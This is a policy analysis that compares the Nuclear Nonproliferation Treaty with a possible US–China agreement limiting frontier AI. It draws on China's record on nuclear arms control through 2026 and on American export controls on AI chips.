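Their old complaints then largely disappeared. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* summarises the statements of 1963 and 1964 without the words "fraud" or "monopoly". A Chinese policy paper of November 2025, published by China Daily, defends the nonproliferation regime against American nuclear sharing. France carried out a last series of underground tests in 1995 and 1996 and then signed a complete test ban, much as de Gaulle had accused the superpowers of doing.

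### Who could afford to refuse

France and China opposed the NPT but could not block it, because it needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states to take effect. People's Daily mocked this rule and took the low number as a sign of weakness.

The Nonproliferation Treaty could survive without France and China because they already had the bomb, so their absence did not add to the number of nuclear states. An AI agreement would be at greater risk if a capable third state stayed outside and kept building frontier models, especially if it published them.

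France and China suffered little for refusing because each had a weapon and could expect the others to accept it eventually. India raised many of the same objections to the NPT but did not test until 1974, seven years after the cutoff to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and it remains outside the treaty. This suggests that France and China came to accept the regime more because it admitted them as nuclear-weapon states than because arguments persuaded them. But both were also permanent members of the UN Security Council by the time they joined, and India was not, so these cases cannot separate the effect of an early bomb from that of great-power status.

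The archives also don't show whether an offer of recognition encourages countries to build nuclear weapons. The NPT's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to meet it. If the United States and China announced that any state with a frontier model by a certain future date would count as a holder, they would give South Korea, France and others a reason to hurry.

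## Treaty text: five nuclear-weapon states compared with two AI holders

France and China could join the NPT and keep their weapons because Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. An AI agreement would need its own rule for deciding which states get that privilege, and would apply it to a very different technology.

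### How the treaty closed the group

The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state names no country. In the text published by UNODA, it follows the rules on ratification. Five states qualified by testing a nuclear weapon: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). An explosion was a convenient criterion because it has a definite date and other countries can detect it, so nobody could seriously dispute the list.

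A country could join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had openly exploded a bomb. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes the common belief that Israel had working weapons before the treaty opened for signature. But Israel had not openly exploded one, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Moving the date would require an amendment. Under Article VIII, any amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. Any of the five can therefore keep a sixth state out of their group. The members have never amended the treaty.

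India had the strongest grievance about the 1967 cutoff because it took part in the Geneva negotiations but did not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, while China qualified without taking part. Kumar asks whether Indian leaders misjudged the treaty when they chose not to test before 1967. But India also had another reason to refuse the treaty. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, Indian documents from 1968 show that the government decided against joining before the joint US–Soviet draft of that March, partly to keep open the option of building a bomb. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India anyway, as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* records. This gave India the treaty's main civilian benefit without requiring it to join or give up its weapons.

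### The match with the Security Council

The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a veto. This was not yet true in 1968, when Beijing had nuclear weapons but the government in Taipei, which had none, held China's seat. Taipei signed the NPT that year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A 1971 resolution gave Beijing the Chinese seat in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, as Drun and Glaser (2022) explain in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan’s Access*.

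The treaty came into force in March 1970 with 46 members (Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*), but two of the five nuclear-weapon states, France and China, did not join until 1992. The five-state arrangement that now looks settled took more than two decades to form.

### The two arrangements side by side

| | NPT | Two-holder AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
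| Number and alignment of holders | Five: three Western states, the Soviet Union, and a China hostile to both sides in 1968 | Two rivals |
| Test for becoming a holder | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | None agreed, and the frontier keeps moving |
| Owners of the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Deterrence between holders | Nuclear retaliation | Threats of sabotage, with uncertain effect |
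| Civilian value of what others forgo | Fairly small | Large |
| Holders' promise to give up the privilege | Negotiations on disarmament | None yet |
| Vetoes in the Security Council | All five holders since 1971, and no other state | Both holders, but also Britain, France and Russia |

### Whether two are easier than five

Two holders should find it easier to agree than five, just as a textbook cartel is more stable with two members. The NPT is a poor test of this because the five nuclear-weapon states never negotiated it together. Washington and Moscow wrote most of it, and third states then obtained changes. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes President Johnson's joke that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty" and describes American efforts to prevent Mexican amendments, which partly failed. The NPT is therefore evidence that two rivals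 can draft a nonproliferation treaty, though they were mainly limiting other countries.

An agreement's chance of lasting depends on how many holders it needs. If each holder independently has a 90 percent chance of staying in for a decade, an agreement that needs both of its two holders has an 81 percent chance of lasting that long. One that needs all five of its holders has a 59 percent chance, while one that needs only three of its five has a 99 percent chance.

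The NPT survived for 22 years with only three of the five nuclear-weapon states as parties, but those three included the United States and the Soviet Union. If either had left, the treaty would probably have collapsed. If only those two were indispensable, the treaty's chance of survival in this example was also 81 percent. In that respect, the NPT was more like a two-holder arrangement than the number five suggests.

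A friendly nuclear-weapon state was neither enough to win a state over to the treaty nor always necessary. This weakens the opposite claim, that having five holders spread across several camps made the treaty more acceptable because most states were friendly with at least one. NATO members had the United States, and Eastern European states had the Soviet Union. But West Germany hesitated for months after the negotiations ended, despite American assurances. Australia's prime minister opposed a 25-year commitment to give up the nuclear option when nobody could know how the region would develop. Ireland and Sweden were neutral and had no nuclear protector by treaty, but both joined.

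Nuclear-weapon states also caused problems for the regime by helping friendly states, as French and Chinese dealings with Pakistan showed. With only two AI holders, third states would have fewer sources of such help, and fewer alternatives if their patron let them down. A European government that doubts American nuclear protection can now talk to France or Britain, but under a two-holder AI arrangement its only other choice would be China.

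### A threshold that moves

No event in AI resembles a first nuclear explosion. Suppose that in November 2025 the two governments had defined a holder as any state whose companies had built a model scoring at least 150 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154, would have met the threshold, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145, would not. Both models would have met a threshold of 140, but companies in several other countries might have met it too by the next year.

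The treaty could instead limit the compute that third states use for training. Finke points out that a fixed limit would not stop progress, because companies would keep improving their data and algorithms. If this halved the compute needed for a given result each year, a country restricted to one-eighth of today's frontier compute could match today's frontier models in three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and third states would have to accept each reduction. A single holder or board member could block a reduction under an amendment rule like the NPT's.

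Negotiators could avoid the problem by naming the United States and China in the text, as the UN Charter names the Security Council's permanent members. That would be clear and permanent, but it would remove the appearance of a neutral rule, which the NPT kept by defining nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date instead of naming them.

### Companies as owners

The five governments that promised not to transfer nuclear weapons owned those weapons themselves. For an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing would have to use domestic law to bind the companies that own the models. Governments have used export licences in a similar way to control the private firms that built much of the civilian nuclear equipment regulated by Article III. But those firms sold reactors, and no government allowed them to own nuclear weapons.

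Article III also covers nuclear activities carried out under a state's control "anywhere", and an AI treaty could use similar wording for data centres abroad. But if an American company trained a model in the United Arab Emirates, both governments could claim jurisdiction, or each could say that the other was responsible. A company could also quickly undo years of control over chips by publishing a trained model's parameters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that publishing parameters has no direct nuclear parallel.

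### Retaliation and the timing of a deal

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had to fear that the NPT would leave it helpless. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, trace the treaty to this mutual vulnerability, much as Nuti does, and to a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They contrast the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

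AI falls between these two cases. China is much closer to the American frontier than the Soviet Union was to a bomb in 1946, and it has nuclear weapons. But neither country knows whether it could stop the other from gaining a decisive lead through AI, since sabotage might fail and nuclear threats might not be believable. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the two governments may not agree until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. That inference rests on very few cases, though, and the Baruch Plan failed partly because the Cold War was beginning.

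### What third states would give up

A state that abstains from nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power. According to an argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), this makes nonproliferation much easier than it would be for AI, because power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis. The separation between civilian and military uses is imperfect, since France and Japan have separated plutonium for reactor fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. AI has no such separation, because the same general model can write business software and find weaknesses in a foreign computer network.

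The reward for abstaining would therefore have to be larger. In Verdier's model, a state with an intense rivalry needed a reward of 4 to join. If building the forbidden technology also earned that state 5 in commercial profit, the reward would have to rise to 9. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nonproliferation framework and favour sector-specific rules. Their objection applies most strongly to limits on AI in general. Under an agreement limited to frontier development, third states could still use and adapt most AI, though they would give up an industry and some independence.

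Article V of the NPT, a little-used provision, describes an arrangement similar to renting out access to an AI model. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosions. The article obliges members to make any such benefits available to states without the bomb, at a price that excludes research and development. The nuclear-weapon states would provide the explosion but keep the device. If the same pricing rule applied to AI, third states would pay only for running a model, and the companies that had spent billions on training it would want their governments to cover those costs.

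Third states might also want a promise that the holders' privilege will end. *The Nonproliferation Complex* argues that the NPT's drafters paired abstention with disarmament because they understood that other states would not forgo the bomb forever if the holders kept theirs. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent to disarmament. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, avoids part of the problem by banning something that does not exist yet, so no holder would have to surrender it, although the holders would keep their head start.

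Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This timetable is firmer than Article VI, which has no deadline, but companies that expected the limits to end could spend the five years preparing to race.

### Vetoes outside the arrangement

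A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to all members and the Security Council, and explain what "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice gives the Council time to respond, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and the Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in October 2006. Members of an AI agreement would have much less time to respond. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct, and Finke recommends four months' notice so that members could stay ahead of a state outside the agreement.

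The distribution of vetoes is a greater obstacle. Since 1971, no state that the NPT bars from having nuclear weapons has been able to veto Security Council sanctions against itself. Under a two-holder AI agreement, Britain, France and Russia would have to forgo frontier development but would still have vetoes. If France resumed development, it could block any Council sanctions against it.

The holders could act without the Council by controlling chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting the most advanced chips to participating states, especially to prevent misuse by states outside the American alliance system. The United States and its partners could do much of this alone. China could contribute mainly by not supplying the states they cut off.

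### The 2026 Review Conference

A treaty's terms cannot show how long states will tolerate them. The NPT's wording has stayed the same since 1968, while its members' satisfaction with it has risen and fallen. Hatz notes that, in nuclear history generally, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The review conferences that members hold about every five years give some indication of how satisfied they still are with the bargain.

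Before France and China joined the treaty, members agreed on a final declaration at two of the four review conferences (1975 and 1985), according to the Acronym Institute. They have agreed on one at only two of the seven since (2000 and 2010). A final document needs the consent of every member present, so this record does not show that five holders are harder to manage than three. In 1985, Washington and Moscow cooperated to reach agreement although their arsenals were near their Cold War peak, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

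The eleventh NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft to a decision.

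Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue had also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Such an issue explains why this conference failed, but the draft is better evidence about the treaty's bargain. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even as they quarrelled over one another's arsenals. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists some of the text that was removed or weakened. The draft lost a call for urgency, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United States was prepared to accept the final version. If Iran had also agreed, the conference would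 have counted as a success, although the five would have promised less than before.

The other members had some power, and defeated an American attempt to delete support for the complete ban on nuclear tests. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their obligations while neglecting their own. But the others have mostly kept theirs so far, and the treaty still has 191 members by the UN's count. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

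Discontented governments have protested by joining a second treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. The treaty's first review conference closed in early December 2026 with a joint declaration (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). Members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

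Governments that sign a ban on nuclear weapons have little reason to leave the NPT to build them, but many of these governments would like an AI industry of their own. If the holders broke their promises under an AI agreement, these governments would have a reason to leave and also something to gain by leaving.

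## Diplomatic record: China and three-way nuclear arms control, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly asked China to join it and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons, and China has declined every time. China has far fewer warheads than either, just as it has far less AI compute than the United States, so its answers are useful evidence of how it responds when a stronger rival proposes limits on both countries.

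### The refusals of 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 President Trump said he had discussed a three-way nuclear deal with Beijing and that the Chinese "very much would like to be a part" of it. Three days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it would not take part in any such negotiation (CNN, 2019).

In August 2019, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, said that the gap between China's arsenal and those of the United States and Russia made it unfair to expect China to join three-way arms control "at this stage" (*Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*, 2019). He said the two countries should first cut their own weapons, which would create the conditions for others to take part. He added that France and Britain took the same position. If so, rivalry with Washington cannot be the whole explanation for that position, since both are American allies.

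In June 2020 American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Americans drew attention to China's absence (The Washington Times, 2020). Two weeks later Fu countered that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to cut its arsenal to China's level, but he knew that this would not happen. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) put the required cut at more than 4,500 American warheads.

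That October a Russian journalist asked Fu about the American argument that joining the talks was a privilege of great powers. Fu replied that China did not aspire to become a nuclear superpower (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant*, 2020). Unlike recognition under the NPT, the recognition offered in 2020 came with a limit on China's arsenal, and Beijing did not want it. Recognition as a holder of frontier AI might appeal to Beijing just as little if it came with a cap that kept China behind.

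### One round of talks

China was more willing to discuss arms control than to accept limits. On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, met the American official Mallory Stewart in Washington for the two countries' first arms control talks since 2019. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the Americans asked China to be more open about its arsenal and to help "avert an unconstrained arms race". Nine days later Xi Jinping and President Biden met in San Francisco. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* cites a White House account that the two leaders agreed their officials would keep consulting on arms control.

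The second round never took place. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024)). Washington had likewise broken off a strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Such quarrels can also disrupt an agreement already in force, though it might survive them better than a consultation, which governments can easily cancel. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty over the war in Ukraine, although it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. An AI agreement that depended on regular inspections would face the same risk. A dispute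 over Taiwan would be a particular danger, because Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. Trump turned this down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Washington wanted China in the next agreement and China wanted American and Russian cuts first, so no agreement limited any of the three.

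Later that month China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a conference in Geneva that it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to ask China to join. In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026), he called for "drastic and substantive" cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals, but did not say what number would be enough.

Trump kept raising the subject. After he met Xi in Washington on 24 September, the White House said he had argued for three-way negotiations. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention such negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

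On 16 October a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Trump's statement that he was consulting China and Russia on "denuclearisation". Spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and "not possible", in the wording of Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). The Russian newspaper report *Китай счел нереалистичным требование США по ядерному разоружению* (Vedomosti, 2026) gave the last term as "unrealistic", the word Chinese officials had used in English since 2020. Like Fu in 2019, Mao left room for China to join later.

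The gap she referred to is still large. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives China an estimated 620 warheads and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the figures at 320 for China, 5,800 for the United States and 6,375 for Russia. The US and Russian totals include retired warheads.

China's arsenal has therefore nearly doubled in six years. It would reach 5,000 warheads in about 20 years if it kept doubling at that rate, or in almost 90 years if China kept adding about 50 warheads a year. The Pentagon predicted in 2023 that China would have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require faster growth than either projection.

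### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Xi received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

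The declaration set no limits on any arsenal and no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said it contained no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but the Arms Control Association notes that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

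Still, China had agreed to a three-way dialogue after seven years of rejecting three-way negotiations. The dialogue is partly about other countries' weapons, and Trump said at the summit that the three countries should work together to prevent proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to restrain third states before they limited their own arsenals. If Washington and Beijing followed the same order in AI, they would reach the privilege version of an agreement well before a halt. However, one sentence in a declaration is weak evidence that they would, and the three countries have not yet acted on it.

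Xi called at the summit for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons "over time". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. He may have been signalling flexibility or just avoiding an argument with his guests. His Foreign Ministry had restated the refusal only a month earlier.

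Trump was more specific that morning, telling Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would reduce his by 2,000. That cut would leave the United States with at least 3,000 warheads, about five times China's present number. If his account is right, China was asking for much less than in 2020, when Fu wanted the Americans to come down to China's level. But Trump is the only source for the 2,000 figure, and in 2019 Beijing had publicly contradicted his account of what it wanted.

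### China's reasons

Chinese officials mention the difference in numbers most often. A freeze at present levels or equal percentage cuts would leave the United States and Russia with about eight times as many warheads as China. But if all three had accepted an equal ceiling, such as New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could have more than doubled its arsenal. The gap is therefore a good reason to reject a freeze, but not to reject every limit.

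China's attachment to secrecy explains more, because even a high limit on its weapons would require someone to count them. In the Kommersant interview, Fu said that China had to keep a "certain degree of ambiguity" about the number of weapons it had because its arsenal was so small and the United States was building missile defences.

Suppose an attacker can find and destroy 270 of a country's warheads and intercept 30 more. If the attacker knows that the country has exactly 300, it may expect to escape retaliation. If the country could have as many as 400, up to 100 might get through. An inspection that proves compliance therefore also helps an enemy plan an attack, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

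The argument for secrecy weakens as an arsenal grows. If the same attacker struck a country with 620 warheads, it would face retaliation by 320, even if it had known the exact total. China would again have a reason for secrecy if American defences improved. In May 2026, a week after Trump visited Beijing, Xi and Putin jointly condemned his plan for a missile shield called Golden Dome (Gulf Today (2026)). Fu called nuclear weapons and missile defence "two sides of the same coin" and said that China would insist on discussing defences in any talks with the United States.

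The third reason is China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Fu argued that this policy made China the most open of the nuclear powers about its intentions, and that nobody could expect it to be equally open about how many weapons it has. Shen proposed that all five nuclear-weapon states sign a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

Such a treaty would change little for China, which already has the policy. The United States would give up more, because Washington has kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. The treaty would also be hard to verify, because inspectors who can count missiles cannot check what a government would do in a war. Shen responded to American doubts by proposing to make the promise legally binding, but that would not solve the verification problem.

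### The case that China is playing for time

A more sceptical reading is that China refuses limits because it wants to build up first. The strongest evidence is that its arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020, despite Fu's assurances. He said in 2019 that China would not take part in any nuclear arms race, and in 2020 that its policy of minimum deterrence would not change and that it did not find it necessary "even to enlarge too much" its nuclear forces. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay of September 2020, Beijing was confident of outcompeting Washington in the long run. A government that expects to be stronger later has good reason to put off negotiating, as Fearon's model of bargaining predicts.

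The Arms Control Association explains the buildup as defensive, saying China wants to be sure it could still retaliate after an attack. China defines its minimum arsenal as whatever its security requires, so better American defences would raise the number. The policy is also almost impossible to violate, because Beijing can describe an arsenal of any size as the minimum.

On both readings, China will refuse limits and keep building for now. If China mainly wants to be able to retaliate, it should become more willing to accept inspections and a ceiling as its arsenal becomes harder to destroy, but if it wants to match the United States, it should keep refusing until it has nearly done so. The request that Trump described would support the defensive reading, because China would be offering to stop at a small fraction of the American total. The promised dialogue may show whether the offer was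 real.

### What would a freeze on AI do to the country behind?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, close to its eight-to-one advantage in warheads. A freeze on compute at present levels would therefore look to Beijing much like the nuclear freeze it has refused. A compute freeze would make China's disadvantage permanent and require inspectors to list its data centres. If governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, the other side could use that list to choose targets, and China has fewer data centres to lose.

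A freeze on capability would have nearly the opposite effect. Suppose both countries agreed to build nothing better than the best American model available on the day they signed, and China was seven months behind. American companies would have to stop improving their models at once, while Chinese companies could continue for seven months until they caught up. The United States could still run many more copies, but it would lose its lead in quality. Beijing might welcome the freeze because it would restrict the United States first, and Washington might refuse it for the same reason. Nuclear arms control has no close equivalent, because China could catch up quickly only if the United States and Russia destroyed weapons.

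Beijing might also offer promises about how it would use AI instead of limits on what it could build, as it has done with its no-first-use pledge on nuclear weapons. A promise not to start a cyberattack, for example, would leave China free to catch up. American officials would probably find such a promise as hard to trust as the nuclear pledge.

China may also have found it easier to refuse nuclear arms control than it would to refuse limits on AI. With several hundred warheads, it can deter an attack even if it never catches up with the United States and Russia. A country that trails in AI has no such assurance if the leader gains a decisive and lasting advantage. Chinese officials who believed their country was falling behind in this way would have a strong reason to accept limits that slowed the United States, even on imperfect terms. If they thought AI leads were short and did little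 lasting harm, they could wait, as they have with nuclear weapons.

The record also shows only how China responded to the offers it received. Trump often called for talks, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* found few details of what he meant by denuclearisation. In 2026, American officials sent Russia and China proposals for first steps. Washington has not publicly offered the large cuts that China demands, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have kept its word if Washington had.

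China once signed a nuclear limit that favoured the United States. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and China had carried out about 45 tests by then, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The treaty set the same rule for every country, and China signed it two months after completing its last announced series of tests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and American officials now accuse China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies. If China took the same approach to AI, it would be most likely to accept an equal ban on further development once its companies had built the models it thought it needed.

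## Trade policy: US chip controls on a possible partner

The United States refuses to sell China its most advanced AI chips and, since 2022, has tried to stop companies in other countries from selling them there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, runs these controls. A nonproliferation agreement would need similar controls to keep third states from building frontier AI. But China, the main target of the existing controls, would have to help run the new ones.

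### How the controls work

American companies need a licence to export chips to China that exceed certain performance thresholds. The main measure multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and stays within a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score well above 21,000, so officials refuse applications for them by default.

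TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so controls on exports from the United States would not cover most of them. The US government therefore claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which every leading chip factory uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended this claim to advanced AI chips in October 2022.

Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, exporters need licences for certain chipmaking machines and for supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. American citizens also need permission to help those factories. The Netherlands and Japan make some of the essential machines, and The Cairo Review describes both as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the American policy.

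### From the first rule to overseas data centres

Weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was just as powerful but had slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test and began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this licence requirement as still fully in force.

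In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. It also controlled exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models. The rule came closer than any other American rule to a nonproliferation system, but the United States alone controlled it. Industry and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Washington formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the control on model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

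Policy on individual chips changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and that summer it allowed them again. After meeting Xi Jinping later in the year, Trump said he would allow the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. The January 2026 rule caps a chip's exports to China at half the number sold to US customers. It also requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users and an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment.

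Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this. It took effect on the 19th, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with computing with a combined score above 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes to China.

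### Effects on China's computing

The controls probably explain much of China's small share of the world's AI compute, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The effect on models is harder to see, because China's estimated lag in 2026 is only slightly longer than the earlier average. But without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up. The Cairo Review quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying that DeepSeek might be "a closer competitor" if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but Clark's argument is plausible.

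Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled chips exceeds the total that Chinese companies are known to own. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). An AI agreement would increase the temptation to delay enforcement, since a government that wanted to preserve the agreement might overlook violations of it.

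Legal sales have been small. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". But Chinese companies want more chips than they are getting. Exporters asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

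Beijing is holding back most of the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources, and that several large internet companies have received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia put its licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending in October and said it has no plans to ship more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not have counted chips still awaiting approval, or the stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed.

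China's own chips cannot fill the gap yet, because Huawei produces so little compared with Nvidia. The Chinese government is therefore accepting a shortage of computing power now in order to depend less on the United States later.

### A partner under export control

To keep chips from third states that had agreed to forgo frontier AI, the United States and China would need to agree on which chips to restrict, refuse the same customers and warn each other about smugglers. Singapore and Malaysia are likely routes for smuggling to a third state, but American officials also look there for chips bound for China. If Washington told Beijing which middlemen it was watching, Chinese buyers could avoid them. Beijing also has little reason to shut down smugglers who supply Chinese companies as long as the United States denies those companies chips.

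The Cold War suggests that export controls on a rival do not necessarily prevent a nonproliferation agreement with it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom that restricted exports of advanced technology, including nuclear equipment, to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and helped Washington limit nuclear exports to other countries. But it had a complete nuclear industry and did not need the nuclear equipment that CoCom withheld. China, or at least its companies, does need foreign chips, the same goods that the two countries would have to deny to others.

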